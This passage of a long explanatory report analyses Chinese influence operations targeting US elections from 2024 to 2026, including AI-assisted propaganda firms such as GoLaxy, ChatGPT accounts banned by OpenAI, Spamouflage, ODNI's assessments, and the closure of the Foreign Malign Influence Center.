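GoLaxy claimed in the documents that its "Smart Propaganda System" could follow political debates, identify individual users and quickly produce messages to influence them. It also claimed to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress. Every member named in the documents was a Republican, although the firm had probably collected data on Democrats as well, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The company denied building a bot network or specially collecting data on US officials.

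GoLaxy had profiles of politicians, but former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of the company conducting influence operations in the United States. They also said that China had tried to meddle in "some local elections" in 2024, which lends some support to the idea that it targeted races below Congress, but they gave no examples.

It is also unclear how much of the technology worked as GoLaxy advertised. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described synthetic personas built with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and reported an allegation that GoLaxy had used such personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election. DeepSeek released that model a year after the vote, so any personas used in Taiwan must have been built without it. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had used its system in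 Taiwan to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

GoLaxy resembles the unnamed technology company that ODNI mentioned in July 2024, but the resemblance is weak evidence that they are the same company, and The New York Times did not make that connection. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) found a large commercial market in China for monitoring and manipulating public opinion, with GoLaxy as one of many firms.

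OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. Their users probably worked for another contractor, a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds in comments written with the chatbot, complaining that data centers were raising electricity bills. They also wrote work reports on how to build believable Facebook personas, with posts about everyday life, interactions between accounts, and backups in case Facebook removed the accounts.

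That is more careful planning than Graphika saw in 2024, but most of the posts OpenAI found on X still got little or no engagement. The police-linked user it had exposed in February also described low reach, reporting that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. Generative AI can make American personas easier to invent and correct their grammar, but it does not bring them followers. OpenAI did not report any targeting of candidates.

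Perhaps for that reason, some operators seem to be looking for accounts that already have an audience. On October 30, 2026, Graphika reported that new Spamouflage accounts were posing as US voters on X (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). One account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture, but was now posting pro-China and divisive American content. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it.

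Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies the network, told Tang there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He thought it had been more effective at harassing Chinese people abroad and suppressing their views.

His judgement is about Spamouflage, which is unusually visible because researchers have studied it for years. Cook (2026) wrote in *PRC Media Influence and U.S. Midterms*, a day before Graphika's findings appeared, that public reporting showed no visible Chinese activity aimed at the 2026 elections. But she warned that researchers had paid little attention to WeChat, the messaging app many Chinese-speaking Americans use, or to the Chinese AI models that US developers were adopting.

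## How the assessments were received, and what followed to 2026

Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees welcomed ODNI's updates in July 2024 but said little about China. Mark Warner of Virginia, then chair of the Senate committee, responded to the July 29 update the same day in *Senate Intel Chairman Warner on Election Security Update* (2024), noting that foreign actors were using commercial firms to "launder and refine" their covert operations. That description fits the unnamed Chinese technology company in the update, but the only country Warner named was Russia. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the top Democrat on the House committee, also named only Russia in a statement published by YubaNet (2024), in which he praised the agencies for "leaning forward to be transparent." The agencies were still only watching for a Chinese effort at that point, so the Democrats had little to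 respond to.

The politicians whom Microsoft named in October were more outspoken. Chalfant (2024) collected their statements for the news site Semafor in *Microsoft names Republicans targeted by China-backed influence campaigns*. McCaul called China's hostility "a badge of honor", and Blackburn said she would not be deterred from her mission of "breaking China". Moore said the United States must continue to stand with Israel and Taiwan. Rubio, then the top Republican on the Senate committee, warned that China was becoming more aggressive.

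A Chinese embassy spokesperson told Semafor that presidential elections were America's domestic affair and that China would not interfere in "the US election". This did little to address the assessments of down-ballot influence, because ODNI had said all along that China was staying out of the presidential race. Semafor's story, like Microsoft's list, was about Republicans, so its readers could easily have thought China was working against one party, although ODNI had said two weeks earlier that it was not.

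### Why officials did not name the targets

When Microsoft published its list, ODNI had been saying for almost seven weeks that China was working against particular candidates, but it had not named any. The objection to leaving out the names is that voters could not use the warning. A Tennessee voter who saw posts attacking Blackburn in early October had no way to connect them to it. The omission also left a private company to decide which names the public would hear.

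The government based its reply on the notification rules that Haines had described to senators, under which most warnings stay private. The center had also published the process for notifying the public and others, according to Just Security's *What Just Happened?*, a critique of the center's later closure.

Federal law also requires a briefing when the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI director and the Secretary of Homeland Security jointly determine that a significant foreign campaign is trying to influence a federal election and can attribute it with moderate or high confidence. They then have 14 days to give the briefing, according to the law's text on the government's GovInfo site. The word "significant" leaves them some discretion, and a campaign against a state legislator would not count because the law covers only federal offices.

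These rules explain why officials didn't name the targets, but they don't show that the decision was wise. A better defense is that naming a target can itself affect a race. McCaul and Blackburn immediately used China's hostility as proof of their toughness, and an official announcement shortly before the vote would have given them even better campaign material. That argument was somewhat weaker once Microsoft had published its names, but confirming only some of them could still have shown Beijing which operations US intelligence had missed.

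### The hacking of campaign phones

In late October 2024, US news organizations reported that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks and targeted phones used by Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, as well as people working for the Harris campaign. The reports seem to undercut the judgement that China was not trying to influence the presidential race.

ODNI had distinguished espionage from influence in its September 6 update, and that distinction resolves most of the conflict. Spying becomes election influence when the spies use what they steal to affect the race. Iran did this in 2024, when its hackers broke into the Trump campaign and sent stolen documents to journalists. No similar leak from the Chinese phone hacking became public before the vote.

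China had also spied on campaigns before. In *What Do the Election Security Documents Say About Chinese Interference*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes a CIA paper from July 2020. The CIA reported that Chinese state hackers had targeted Biden's campaign and had been trying since 2018 to get into the personal email accounts of senior US officials. Most of the agencies still concluded that China had not tried to change the outcome of the 2020 election.

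However, stolen material can be used long after the theft. Harding also describes a June 2020 item in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary for the president and senior officials. It reported a Chinese attempt to blackmail an administration official by threatening to release damaging information on social media. The agencies considered the threat credible. China could use information from a candidate's phone the same way once the candidate was in office. ODNI's updates did not address the phone hacking because the last one was issued on October 21, before the hacking became news.

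### The unpublished post-election assessment

US intelligence agencies completed a classified assessment of the 2024 election in 2025, but ODNI had not released a public version by late September 2026. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) described the assessment's findings, citing anonymous sources. The agencies found no evidence that any foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the presidential election. They also found that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, of which Russia's was the most significant, and that China had used its influence capacity "to target specific races".

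The agencies had more time to reach this conclusion, which supports the judgement ODNI made before the vote. But it comes from one secondhand sentence about China, with no mention of specific races, methods or a confidence level.

The public version is long overdue. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, the Director of National Intelligence must by law publish the findings within 60 days of the end of each federal election cycle, as far as possible without revealing sources or methods. For 2024 that meant early January 2025, while Haines was still in office, so both administrations missed the deadline. ODNI was also late with its assessments of the 2020 election, published after four months, and the 2022 midterms, published after 13. For 2024, more than 22 months had passed when Matishak's sources said they expected a public version soon.

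### The closure of the center

On August 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she was cutting ODNI's workforce by more than 40 percent and dismantling the Foreign Malign Influence Center. ODNI's *FACT SHEET* presents her argument that the center was redundant because parts of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center "already monitor" foreign efforts to influence Americans.

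She also accused the center of political bias. She wrote that ODNI's "hyper-focus" on elections had begun in 2017, after what she called a "manufactured" assessment that Putin had wanted to help Trump win. She alleged that the previous administration had used the center and its predecessors "to justify the suppression of free speech" and censor its opponents. Her main example was the New York Post's October 2020 story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. According to Gabbard, the Election Threats Executive had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses shortly before Twitter removed the story.

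That example does little to support her case against the center. It dates from almost two years before the center opened, when Trump was president. It also describes coordination with the companies but gives no evidence that intelligence officials asked Twitter to remove anything. Gabbard did not dispute the center's 2024 findings on China.

Her point about redundancy is stronger, because the National Intelligence Council had written the assessments of the 2020 and 2022 elections, so expertise existed elsewhere in ODNI. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab replied that the center's job was to sort through assessments from across the government and alert decision-makers. "It wasn't redundant, it was supposed to solve for redundancy," he said in an AP report carried by Newsday. The inconsistent terminology that Zulauf found in the 2020 analysis supports his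 argument.

Just Security called the closure "a gift to America's adversaries" and rejected the charge of censorship. The center had neither recommended suppressing particular sources nor told people what to believe, and it had taken care to explain Iran's efforts against Trump. By then the administration had also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence, closed a State Department office that countered foreign disinformation, and made deep cuts at the agency that helps protect election systems. Reactions in Congress followed party lines. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised Gabbard's cuts to ODNI, while Warner doubted that they would strengthen national security.

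Gabbard moved the center's core functions to the National Intelligence Council and ODNI's Mission Integration division. She expected this to save at least $7 million a year, about 1 percent of the savings she claimed for her reorganization. The law does not allow the center to close formally until the end of 2028, so she was ending it, in Brooking's words, "in all but name".

### The 2026 dispute over China and the 2020 election

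In May 2026, Trump created a White House task force to advise him on declassifying documents. CNN reported that Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who led the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, helped run the declassification. He worked with Kurt Olsen, the White House official leading efforts to reinvestigate the 2020 election, and the conservative journalist John Solomon. ODNI also coordinated with Ratcliffe, who had played a leading part in the original dispute over China before he became CIA director.

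On July 16, Trump said in a televised address that China had illicitly acquired 220 million US voter files, starting in the 2020 election cycle. He accused intelligence officials of keeping this secret. The White House's *SETTING THE RECORD STRAIGHT* (2026) argued that officials had deliberately withheld assessments from Trump while he was president.

Much of the information was easily available to the public. *FactChecking Trump's Election Security Speech* (2026), by the nonpartisan group FactCheck.org, noted that in 2020, 30 states and Washington, D.C., had essentially no restrictions on who could buy their voter files. An April 2020 assessment, public since 2022, stated that Chinese intelligence officials had analyzed several states' voter data to study public opinion.

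The newly released documents are also vague about how China got the data. According to Harding, one describes a Chinese collection of about 205 million records, and another describes Chinese analysis of data from 18 states. Neither document is dated, and they may or may not concern the same data.

The White House still maintained that this was election interference. In a fact sheet approved by the heads of four agencies, including ODNI and the CIA, the White House (2026) stated that the official definition covers targeting voter registration "infrastructure or data". The definition it quotes matches the one in the 2020 assessment, which covers voter registration but does not mention data. Copying a voter list does not change anyone's registration, and the agencies had long treated Chinese collection of voter data as research. The fact sheet also quotes a warning that adversaries could alter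 records to stop people from voting, but it gives no evidence that China did so.

The White House asked why the Biden administration had prosecuted Iranian hackers who took only 100,000 voter files. Those hackers had gone on to threaten voters, including with emails that claimed to be from the Proud Boys. The documents do not show that China used its data in a comparable way.

The documents give more support to the White House's claim that analysts understated China's role. In one email, National Security Agency (NSA) staff wrote that they had "deliberately massaged" an item for the President's Daily Brief to avoid any direct link to the election. The White House's *Election Integrity* page also describes an NSA analyst's account of a March 2020 meeting. In that account, the agency's deputy director blocked a report on foreign targeting of US elections because he feared it would make the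 NSA look like part of the "deep state".

The FBI had also recalled a report alleging that China made fake driver's licenses so that its sympathizers could vote for Biden. Harding thought the recall was prudent because the source got the rumor from a friend, who had heard it from a Communist Party official. She interpreted the NSA email as an attempt to avoid an extra round of editing and leave election questions to a specialist team.

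Harding also described a 30-page email exchange in which CIA and FBI analysts argued that China was collecting information but doing little to influence voters on a large scale. The National Intelligence Officer for Cyber and the director for election threat analysis were less convinced. When the group could not agree on wording, the two dissenters decided to write a separate memorandum. Harding considered this a normal and healthy disagreement.

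Her account is probably too generous, given that Zulauf had found political pressure from both directions. But the evidence of a cover-up is much weaker. Trump received the classified assessment, including the dissent, before he left office. The Associated Press reviewed the documents in *Trump says these documents prove his false claims of election fraud* (2026) and found that they did not confirm his claims.

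Little of this bears on 2024. Solomon told reporters after the speech that the agencies had "zero evidence" that a foreign power had "flipped a vote in 2020, '22 or '24". That is consistent with the 2024 updates, which alleged influence, not vote tampering. The White House also cited an October 2024 intelligence memorandum stating that China, Iran and Russia had the technical capability to access some election-related networks, but that capability alone does not show that China tried to use it.

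The possible reluctance of China analysts matters more, because if it lasted until 2024, the agencies may have understated China's activity. That would cast more doubt on their judgement about the presidential race than on their finding about down-ballot races. But by 2022 the agencies were reporting with high confidence that China was working for and against particular candidates, so any reluctance had probably weakened.

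### The 2026 midterms

Despite Trump's warnings about foreign interference, his administration told the public less about it than ODNI had in 2024. It gave Congress a classified report on threats to the midterms months after the May deadline. In September 2026, officials told congressional intelligence staff and lawmakers that they would write two more classified reports before the vote but issue no public warnings, according to Matishak. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* noted that Trump did not publicly raise Chinese meddling when Xi Jinping visited Washington that month.

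The public therefore learned about the agencies' findings mainly from members of Congress. On October 21, Himes described a new classified assessment that found China was again engaging in targeted influence efforts (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Iran and North Korea were active too, and Russia was trying to harm the Democrats. Himes and Warner said no country was trying to hack election infrastructure or tamper with votes.

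Both men are Democrats and had a political reason to stress that last point. CBS News reported that they feared Trump would use a claim of foreign interference to reject the results, and had "war-gamed" their response. But that fear gave them little reason to exaggerate China's role, and their account fits the pattern of 2022 and 2024. They did not publicly identify any races, and "targeted" could refer to particular candidates or groups of voters.

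Outside researchers, including Linvill and Cook, found no sign that China played a pivotal part. The classified finding could still be right, because researchers could easily miss a small operation against a few candidates, especially on platforms they rarely study.

State officials and technology companies said they were getting less federal help, just as AI was making foreign operations easier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*). In July, the Brennan Center's *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026) had accused ODNI of neglecting its duty to help states guard against foreign threats.

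Warner and Himes reported better access under Jay Clayton, the new Director of National Intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). Himes also obtained a commitment that officials would update his committee on foreign threats in real time through election day. The public's next official account of China's activities should be the assessment of the midterms, which the law requires ODNI to publish by early January 2027.
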